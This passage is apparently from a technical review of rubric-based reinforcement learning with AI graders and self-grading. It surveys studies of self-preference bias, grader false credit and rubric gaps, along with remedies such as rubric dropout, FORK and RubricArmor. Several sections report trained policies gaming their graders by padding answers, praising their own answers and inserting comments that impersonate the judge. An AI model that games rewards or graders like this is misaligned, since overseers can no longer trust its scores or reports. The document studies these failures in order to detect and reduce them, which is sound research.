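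SERPO's results are the best evidence that a loop without outside information can stay relevant for a while, since GPT-5.1's scores with the physicians' rubrics kept rising. But comparing a model's answers only reveals differences among them. If all eight answers to the question about the father's tight chest recommend an antacid and none mentions emergency services, the best of them still becomes the "good" example, and the rubric writer has no reason from the comparison to add the most important criterion, which is telling the user to call emergency services.

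## Self-grading checked against known answers

A grader's mistakes are hard to prove on open-ended tasks. Ant Group checked its live self-grader with GPT-4.1, and Meta checked its frozen one with Claude Sonnet 4, but both reference models often disagree with human experts. When two graders disagree about a research plan, their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. In mathematics and programming, a program can check whether an answer is correct, so researchers can have a model grade answers without seeing the key and then count its errors exactly.

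Known answers also help to separate a justified preference from a bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) gives the example of two summaries, one more abstract and the other more descriptive. A model may have good reason to prefer its own summary, but it is making an error if it prefers its own wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

The results may not carry over fully to rubric grading. Rubric grading could be more reliable, since a grader without the key has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem, while a physician's rubric lists much of what the grader should look for. But it could also be less reliable, because a criterion such as "uses a tone suited to a frightened user" is far more open to interpretation than a number. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on Google DeepMind's alignment blog, calls the two kinds of task crisp and fuzzy, and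 notes that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

### How graders treat their own failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models write answers and then grade the answers of all twelve, one criterion at a time. They looked at the criteria that an answer failed and counted how often the grader marked them as met. Their measure of self-preference is

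$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false-credit rate on the grader's own answers}}{\text{average false-credit rate on unrelated models' answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the grader is as lenient with other models' answers as with its own, so a grader that is equally lenient with all models does not count as biased. The denominator excludes models from the grader's own family, because graders often favour those too.

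The researchers used three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. They took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench and treated each test as a criterion, so the grader had to predict whether a program would pass it. HealthBench has no program to check answers, so they used the majority vote of five large models as the correct verdict. In the table, parentheses mark ratios whose 95% interval includes 1.

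| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | (1.47) | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | (1.30) | 5.97 | (1.00) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | (0.98) | 1.78 | (0.93) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | (1.15) | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | (0.83) | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | (1.05) | (1.08) | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | (1.06) | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | (1.12) | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | (1.05) | 1.17 | 0.80 |
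| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | (1.03) | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | (1.03) | (0.97) | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | (1.03) | 1.54 | 1.16 |

Self-preference is common but far from universal. On code, eight graders clearly favoured themselves and the other four showed no clear effect. On IFEval, almost every ratio was above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On HealthBench, six graders favoured themselves and four were harder on their own answers than on those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick favoured itself on code but was harder on itself in medicine, so a model's ratio on one task poorly predicts its ratio on another.

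GPT-5 has a ratio of 20 even though it is the most accurate grader of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly expected them to pass 128 of these, or 38%. It made the same mistake on an average of 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed, which gives the ratio of 20. The 128 mistakes hardly affect its accuracy because they make up about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts.

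The ratio therefore doesn't measure how generous a grader is overall. Llama 4 Scout marked as passed 79% of the tests that its own programs failed, about twice GPT-5's rate, but its ratio was only 1.17 because it did the same for 68% of other models' failures. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B marked as met 141 of the 143 instructions it had failed to follow. Its ratio was only 1.03 because it also missed nearly all of other models' failures, and its accuracy was still 89% because most instructions had been followed.

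Part of GPT-5's ratio arises because a strong programmer's errors tend to be subtler than a weak one's, and so harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was 7.1 against gpt-oss-120b, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. The published interval of 17 to 25 is also too narrow, because it treats every test as independent, although one faulty program can fail many tests for the same reason. The ratio probably remains well above 1 after both corrections. The simplest explanation is that a model that misreads a problem while writing a program misreads it again while grading.

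The ratios in medicine are small but can still affect a ranking. GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, after adjusting for each grader's general leniency. The five-model vote behind these figures includes one model from each grader's family, so it may share some of the grader's bias. Excluding the grader's own family from the vote raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26. Self-preference was stronger in conversations about communication and emergency referrals (the category that would include the question about the father's tight chest), but the estimates for single topics are imprecise.

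Using several graders reduces the problem. On code, a majority vote of five large models from different families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2, and also lowered it for three of the other four members. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically clear. A vote removes only mistakes that most members don't share, and some mistakes are common to many models. On tests that all twelve models had failed, the five graders agreed with one another more than chance would explain. The correct verdict was always "failed", so the extra agreement must come from giving false credit to the same programs.

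### When self-preference cancels out

A bonus of 4.6 points matters when someone uses GPT-5 to compare GPT-5 with its competitors. It may have no effect in training, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. In self-grading, the policy normally wrote all of those answers, so they can all receive the same bonus.

The table shows four answers graded on a rubric with only positive criteria. The grader credits every point an answer gets right. In the middle columns, it also credits 38% of the points each answer misses, which is GPT-5's rate when grading its own programs. In the last two columns, that rate applies only to the worst answer, and the rate for the others is 2%.

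| True score | True advantage | Average score, 38% for all | Advantage | Average score, 38% for the worst only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | −0.64 | 0.57 | −0.64 | 0.31 | −1.15 |
| 0.1 | −1.22 | 0.44 | −1.22 | 0.44 | −0.66 |

When the grader favours all four answers equally, the advantages don't change. The scores only move closer together, which slows training. When the grader favours only the worst answer, that answer scores higher than a better one. Training then discourages the better answer nearly twice as strongly as the worst one.

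Constant self-preference is thus more of a problem for evaluation than for training. This also applies to pairwise grading. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when a grader compared its own answer directly with another model's than when it checked answers against criteria. Kimi K2's critic compares answers in pairs, but they all come from K2, so this finding is not evidence against Moonshot's method. The bias would not cancel if a group also contained a teacher's answer, because the grader might then mark down the example the policy should learn from.

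The preference seems to vary, however. On code, the average ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a grader's own answers and 5.3 for the longest quarter. On HealthBench it rose less, from 0.96 to 1.10. Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine open models whether they had written each answer. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for their own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. If the same differences exist among answers to a single prompt, a policy could raise its reward by writing longer answers or using a more recognisable style. The study doesn't test this, because it compares answers to many prompts and involves no training. Some of the link with length may arise because harder problems call for longer answers.

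The ratio is also the wrong measure for predicting what happens in training. A grader that gives false credit to long answers, whoever wrote them, could have a ratio of 1 and still reward padding. Developers would instead need to know how the false-credit rate varies among the policy's own answers to the same prompt.

When the answers in a group are equally good, differences in self-preference alone could determine their advantages. *EFRame* (2025) describes a similar effect from a secondary reward, such as one for length, when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

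### Wrong answers that a self-grader accepts

A self-play experiment from July 2026 tested how much false credit can grow during training. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a training loop similar to that of the 2024 self-rewarding experiments. In each of two rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 128 questions four times each and graded its answers without the answer key. The researchers paired answers it accepted with answers it rejected and trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO. A program then checked the model's answers to 1,319 other questions.

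Averaged over three runs, the self-grader's pass rate on these test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The final gap was 74 percentage points, out of a possible 80 at that accuracy. Meta's experiment showed a similar gap but had no answer key to confirm it.

The grader rated the correctness of the final answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark, and had no rubric with separate criteria. Its prompt described it as a strict educational grader. It was told to solve the problem independently, to ignore any instructions in the answer, and never to give a zero merely because there was no answer key. That last rule may have encouraged leniency. The grader also had to reply in a fixed format within 256 tokens, which left little room for solving the problem.

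The description of the training loop does not specify whether the self-judge kept its original weights or changed with the policy. If it changed, it could have passed more answers just by becoming more lenient. But two models that took no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers afterward. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% before and 92% after. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing, whether or not the self-judge had changed.

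In a control, the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of the ones the grader accepted. Accuracy rose by about three points, and they conclude that the inflation came from the self-grader's verdicts, not the training algorithm. Even with perfect verdicts, however, the model improved very little in two short rounds. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that self-grading can reward false answers, but the flat accuracy under self-grading is weaker evidence that it prevents learning.

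The low accuracy was partly due to the set-up, which required the policy to give its answer and a short explanation in a fixed format without reasoning first. The same model solved 93% of the problems when it could work through them. Wrong answers were therefore unusually common, which gave the grader more chances to reward mistakes. If a policy is right 95% of the time, its pass rate can exceed its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

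The effect also appeared in larger models. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the final gap between pass rate and accuracy on a sample of 128 test questions was 53 to 64 points at every size. A partial repeat with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy showed a weaker separation between the two. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and grader, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points and the answers grew longer in three of five runs, but the pass rate did not rise in the other two. Whether the problem appears can therefore depend on chance alone, which is another reason for caution about results from single runs, including Ant Group's.

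Selecting answers can have the same effect without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then graded them and chose the one it considered best. The pass rate according to its grades exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the chosen one. Selection raised the share of programs that worked only from 27% to 29%. This result shows why human annotators matter in Motwani and colleagues' work on fiction.

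### Errors shared by different models

Adding graders from other families helped less here than in the self-preference study. In one run, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma graders all accepted the same 55% of wrong answers after training. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 47%, so much of the overlap arises because each grader was so lenient. But some of the overlap was new. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three accepted only after training, 117 were on questions where none of them had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

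When the policy was rewarded only for answers that all three graders accepted, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model not used in the reward also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. A vote that reduces bias in a fixed set of answers may therefore offer much less protection once a policy trains against it.

The researchers think the graders judged whether an answer looked plausible instead of whether it was right. They tested this by changing when the grader worked on the problem. When told to recalculate and to reject an answer if uncertain, the grader still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The model and the text it was grading were the same in both cases. The researchers also used a version of this method as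 the training reward, with a grader that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. No wrong answer in the sample earned a reward, and accuracy again stayed about the same.

Writing its own solution first helps a grader only if it can solve the problem. On code, this step made the 1.7-billion-parameter model a worse grader because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't suit tasks such as replying to a worried patient, where two good replies may have few words in common.

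A rubric can partly serve as an answer key, because it gives the grader a standard that someone set before the answer existed. But if a criterion asks for the correct dose without stating it, the grader has to judge the dose without a reference, much like a grader marking mathematics without the key.

### A grader that stayed reliable during training

Training against a model's verdicts does not always produce this gap. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harder mathematics. The grader was a separate, frozen model about 15 times as large, built by their company, FuturixAI. The policy was therefore trained with a stronger grader rather than grading itself, but the researchers recorded how the grader performed as the policy's answers changed.

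The grader reads a problem and an answer and gives a probability p that the final answer is correct. It never sees the key. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, since models can favour whichever option comes first. They then convert the average into the reward:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The constants a and b calibrate the rewards, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor set them to 1.036 and −0.556, using 1,024 answers of known correctness from four other models. A raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71, and 0.5 becomes 0.36, so the main effect is to lower the rewards.

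During 100 training steps the policy wrote 25,600 answers. A program checked each one against the answer key and logged the result, which was not used for the reward. The table compares this run with others that differed only in the reward. The ordinary judge was the base model from which the company had built its grader. Its verdict came from the probabilities of the two option letters, and the researchers calibrated it the same way. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems that the policy did not train on.

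| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average reward minus true accuracy, during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Calibrated grader | 76.8% | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated grader stayed slightly too strict throughout the run, and the policy improved about as much as it did with the answer key. The random reward had no clear effect, so the grader's verdicts must have produced the gain. The policy's answers grew longer, which was a warning sign in other experiments, but they grew by the same amount when the answer key was the reward.

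The ordinary judge's average reward, like the calibrated judge's, stayed below the true accuracy throughout, and the difference between the two trained policies is within the margin of error, so the table doesn't support crediting calibration with preventing reward hacking. Both judges were much larger than the policy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor accept that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak model.

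A second run helps narrow down the explanation. The policy trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed, with a reward that combined the grader's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error. Only 17% of the policy's answers were correct, an even lower share than in the school mathematics experiment. The grader became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28. The policy also improved less than before, reaching 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key. But the grader marked only 9% to 10% of wrong answers as correct throughout the run, whereas the self-grader in the school mathematics experiment had accepted about two-thirds of them from the start.

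Low accuracy alone therefore does not make false credit grow. The grader's initial false-credit rate seems a more likely cause, because training can reinforce a convincing mistake only if the grader accepts it. The experiments also differ in training algorithm, answer length and grader size, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each kind of training only once. Two of the five Gemma runs also showed no inflation, so a single run without inflation can't rule it out.

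### Checking the grader on current answers

Both mathematics studies tested the grader on answers that the policy wrote during or after training. A test on older answers could have missed the change entirely, because the self-play policy's later mistakes were the ones that all three families of grader failed to catch. Ant Group's macro-F1 test has this weakness.

A check against known answers also has to measure how well the grader ranks answers to the same prompt. In groups of eight answers with only one correct, Agnihotri and Kapoor's grader ranked the correct answer first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge and 12.5% by chance. In 57% of all groups, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so better ranking could not help there.

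For open-ended tasks, people have to supply the correct verdicts, but they need not supply many. If a grader wrongly credits 10% of failed criteria, a sample of 200 failed criteria estimates that rate with a standard error of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a rise to 20%. About 40 answers would supply 200 failed criteria if each conversation had 11 criteria and about half were unmet, as on HealthBench Hard after training. Criteria from the same answer are not fully independent, so a somewhat larger sample would be safer.

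To show whether false credit is rising only for long answers, physicians would have to repeat the exercise several times during training, each time with both long and short answers to the same prompts.

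## Grader errors, gaps in the rubric, and remedies

A policy can earn a higher reward in two ways without writing better answers. The grader may credit criteria that an answer fails, or the rubric may omit something important, in which case even a perfect grader rewards the wrong answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, May 2026) measures both effects. Its graders were all separate models from the policy, so it does not test self-grading directly. Much of it should still apply, because a weak grader and a strong one made the same kinds of mistake, and an omission in the rubric misleads training whichever model grades.

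The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using model-written rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and gpt-oss-120b, a more accurate grader, in another. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers for comparison but supplied no rewards.

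### How much of the new credit is false

Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{points of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{points of all newly credited criteria}}$$

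If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. Because the rate counts only new credit, it leaves out mistakes the grader was already making before the latest stretch of training.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate in medicine rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end about two-thirds of the apparent progress was false. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. With gpt-oss-120b it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. More capable policies exploited the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, just as much. When the researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

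The rate can rise even if the policy stops finding new exploits. The policy writes fresh answers at each checkpoint, so some verdicts change by chance, and once real improvement slows, false credit makes up more of the remaining gains. But the answers from the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini did get worse late in training. When GPT-4.1 graded them on HealthBench with the physicians' rubrics, the policy's score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b ended at 0.316.

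An ordinary test of graders would not have predicted such a large difference. On older models' answers to medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 against human experts was 0.763 and gpt-oss-120b's was 0.802. The panel members scored between 0.797 and 0.809, about the same as gpt-oss-120b, so their verdicts are a useful but fallible reference.

Before training, the researchers also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B as a possible grader. Meta used a version of the same model as its frozen self-grader. In medicine, 37.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts gave false credit, compared with 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.8% for gpt-oss-120b. These are shares of all verdicts, including those on criteria the answers met. If the untrained policy met about 30% of the criteria, as its scores suggest, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit for more than half of the criteria the answers failed to meet, GPT-4o-mini for about 15% and gpt-oss-120b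 for about 7%.

That figure is a poor starting point for self-grading, but it probably depends on the grading procedure. Scale AI's graders judged the whole rubric in one reply, unlike Meta's and Ant Group's. The earlier estimate for Ant Group's Qwen3-32B, a similar-sized model, was only about 17% of missing points.

### Kinds of mistaken credit

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit and had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the user whose father has a tight chest.

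| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires advice to call emergency services and not to drive to hospital. The answer only recommends the call. |
| The grader credits something that the answer merely implies | 34.6% | The criterion requires an explanation of why waiting is dangerous. The answer says not to wait but gives no reason. |
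| The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point | 29.4% | The criterion requires naming pain that spreads to the arm as a warning sign. The answer mentions arm pain from lifting boxes. |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and hardly changed during training. A self-grader would probably make these errors too. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones partly remedies the most common error, whichever model is grading.

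### Higher scores and worse answers

To look for gaps in the rubrics, the researchers took the policy trained on medical prompts with gpt-oss-120b, the strong grader, and compared it with the model it started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without them. Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

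| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The make-up of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% concerns errors or content that should not be there. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. As on HealthBench, this balance favours longer answers.

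During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. By the end, the policy met 42.5% of the criteria that reward inclusion, up from 27.6%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria were longer and contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The policy therefore seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would change the answers.

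A better grader reduced the damage but did not prevent it. GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with gpt-oss-120b. A model that grades itself would risk the remaining loss even if it applied its rubric perfectly. Ant Group's longer, less readable answers and Meta's needlessly complicated plans fit the same pattern.

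The result depends partly on the judges' instructions, which said to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared other trained policies against the same starting model under these instructions and under a different set. One policy won 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. Penalising false claims is a sensible priority for medical advice, but no human compared the answers, so it is uncertain how many people would share the panel's preference for the untrained model.

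### Which biases a policy exploits

A real grader has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by giving graders a known bias. Their training environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary rubric score:

$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5\,b$$

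Here b is 1 if a second grader detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both graders were Qwen3.5-27B, so this was not self-grading. The researchers tried four features, one per run, on HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

| Feature that earns the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Exploited from step 116 | Exploited |
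| A particular output format | Exploited from step 301 | Not exploited |
| Praise of the answer itself | Exploited from step 478 | Exploited |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | Exploited |

The policy tended to exploit a feature sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers at the start of training. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when a feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. On VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.09 for the particular words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, which matches the order in the table. The three biases exploited on HealthBench, from steps 68 to 460, followed the same pattern. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a good answer, including features that did not make it good, so the policy soon produces them often enough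 to learn about the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

Self-praise was slow to appear on VerInstruct but did the most harm there. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. On a separate test of instruction-following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

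Policies also learn to address the grader even when nobody has planted a bias. Moonshot had to prohibit Kimi K2 from explaining why its answers were good. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind in which a policy trained against an ordinary model judge began to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

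CHERRL's bonus is large and perfectly consistent, so it probably exaggerates how easily a policy finds a real bias. The results on timing still suggest a risk for self-grading. A model may favour, as a grader, features that it already produces as a writer, in which case the policy would find the bias with little searching. Nobody has tested this in CHERRL.

### Stopping before the answers get worse

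The simplest remedy is to stop training at the right moment, but the training reward doesn't show when that is. Meta used an outside grader, Claude, to choose its stopping point. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it would write if it could see the rubric.

The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. The policy then calculates the probability of every token in these answers twice, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

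$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt},\, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Suppose the policy typically gives a token a probability of 75% with the rubric and 60% without it. The gap in log probability is then log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 68%, the gap shrinks to −0.10. A gap of zero would mean that the rubric no longer affected the token's probability.

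In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward kept rising until or nearly until the end. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, using the gap to decide when to stop lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100, a small improvement over the 0.45 to 1.81 points lost by stopping at the highest training reward.

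The gap also doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out, because its target is the answer the policy writes to satisfy the rubric. In medicine, with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint. But the panel, judging without the rubric, rated that checkpoint's answers well below the starting model's.

The researchers did not test the signal with a self-grader. It seems well suited to one because it needs no stronger model, but it would lose its value as a check if developers also trained the policy to close the gap. The self-distillation method of Rezaei and colleagues does something similar.

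### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. They remove the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so the scores remain comparable.

Random removal doesn't change which answers training favours on average. If each criterion has a probability f of being absent, an answer's expected lead over its group shrinks to 1 − f of its size, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels this. What changes is the reliability of the lead. Its variance is

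$$f(1-f)\sum_k (\text{points by which criterion } k \text{ puts the answer ahead})^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one on a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f at 0.5, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Training should then reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion, though Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

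They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to other benchmarks. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench Hard, highest score | Average, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, highest score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
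| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout of rubric criteria raised peak scores little or not at all, so a developer who could stop training at the right time would gain little from it. It did slow the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The method worked somewhat better when it dropped criteria with similar meanings together, because otherwise the model can keep earning reward for the same trick through a near-duplicate criterion. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

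The opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, finished at 27.0 on HealthBench Hard, below ordinary training. These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Dropout adds almost no overhead, so it would be easy to try with a self-grader, which the paper does not do. The nearest existing test is Motwani and colleagues' work on fiction, where a frozen self-grader used a growing rubric. Dropout cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

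### Rewarding precision

Ordinary rubric rewards measure what researchers on search engines call recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Their reward, FORK, combines the two:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

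When β is 1, precision and recall count equally. An answer with 20 sentences, 8 of them necessary and correct, has a precision of 0.4. If its recall is 0.6, its reward is 0.48. If the policy doubles the answer's length and gains only two more such sentences, recall might rise to 0.7, which would increase an ordinary rubric reward. But precision would fall to 0.25, reducing the combined reward to 0.37.

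The grader decides whether a sentence is necessary by matching sentences to criteria. The sentences that address a criterion share one unit of credit equally, so five sentences that repeat the same warning get a fifth of a unit each. The grader sets a threshold, and a sentence whose credit falls below it counts as unnecessary.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts with a separate model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as the grader. GPT-5.4 judged the results using the same instructions as in Scale AI's study.

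| Training | Rubric points earned | Characters per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| With two general criteria added | 37.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| With more weight on errors and unwanted content | 36.4% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The added criteria in the third row required the answer to contain nothing unnecessary and nothing false. They may have been ineffective because a long answer nearly always breaks such a rule somewhere. A criterion that every answer in a group fails cannot affect the advantage, whereas scoring the share of sentences that break the rule still distinguishes an answer with two errors from one with ten.

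Of the remedies here for gaps in the rubric, FORK has the largest measured effect. On HealthBench prompts, judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 74.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary reward. On RubricHub prompts, FORK's win rate was 84.8% under the second set of judging instructions. However, it has not yet been tested with human judges.

It would also be hard for a self-grader, which the researchers did not try. The grader has to recognise false claims without a reference, and a copy of the policy is likely to share the misconceptions that produced them. Omissions in the rubric also affect precision, because a sentence that addresses no criterion counts as unnecessary. If the rubric for the father's tight chest did not mention emergency services, an ordinary reward would give no credit for advice to call them, but FORK would penalise it.

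### Repairing rubrics before training

A remedy for omissions has to change the rubric itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this before training starts, with a method called RubricArmor. One model plays several roles in a loop of up to seven rounds:

1. As an attacker, it writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate grader checks that the answer really gets full marks, and a quality judge confirms the defect.
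3. A repairer revises the rubric so that the defective answer loses points.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and leaves the other valid criteria intact.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The first rubric checked only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location. The rubrics improved without growing much; in one test, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

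The researchers measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two answers the higher score. Over nine sets of answer pairs, this accuracy averaged 70.1% for rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly, 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the defective answer.

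They then trained three small models with the rubrics and compared five measures for each. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the directly written rubrics and 33.6% with RubricArmor's. These results are good evidence of better rubrics but, as the researchers acknowledge, only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

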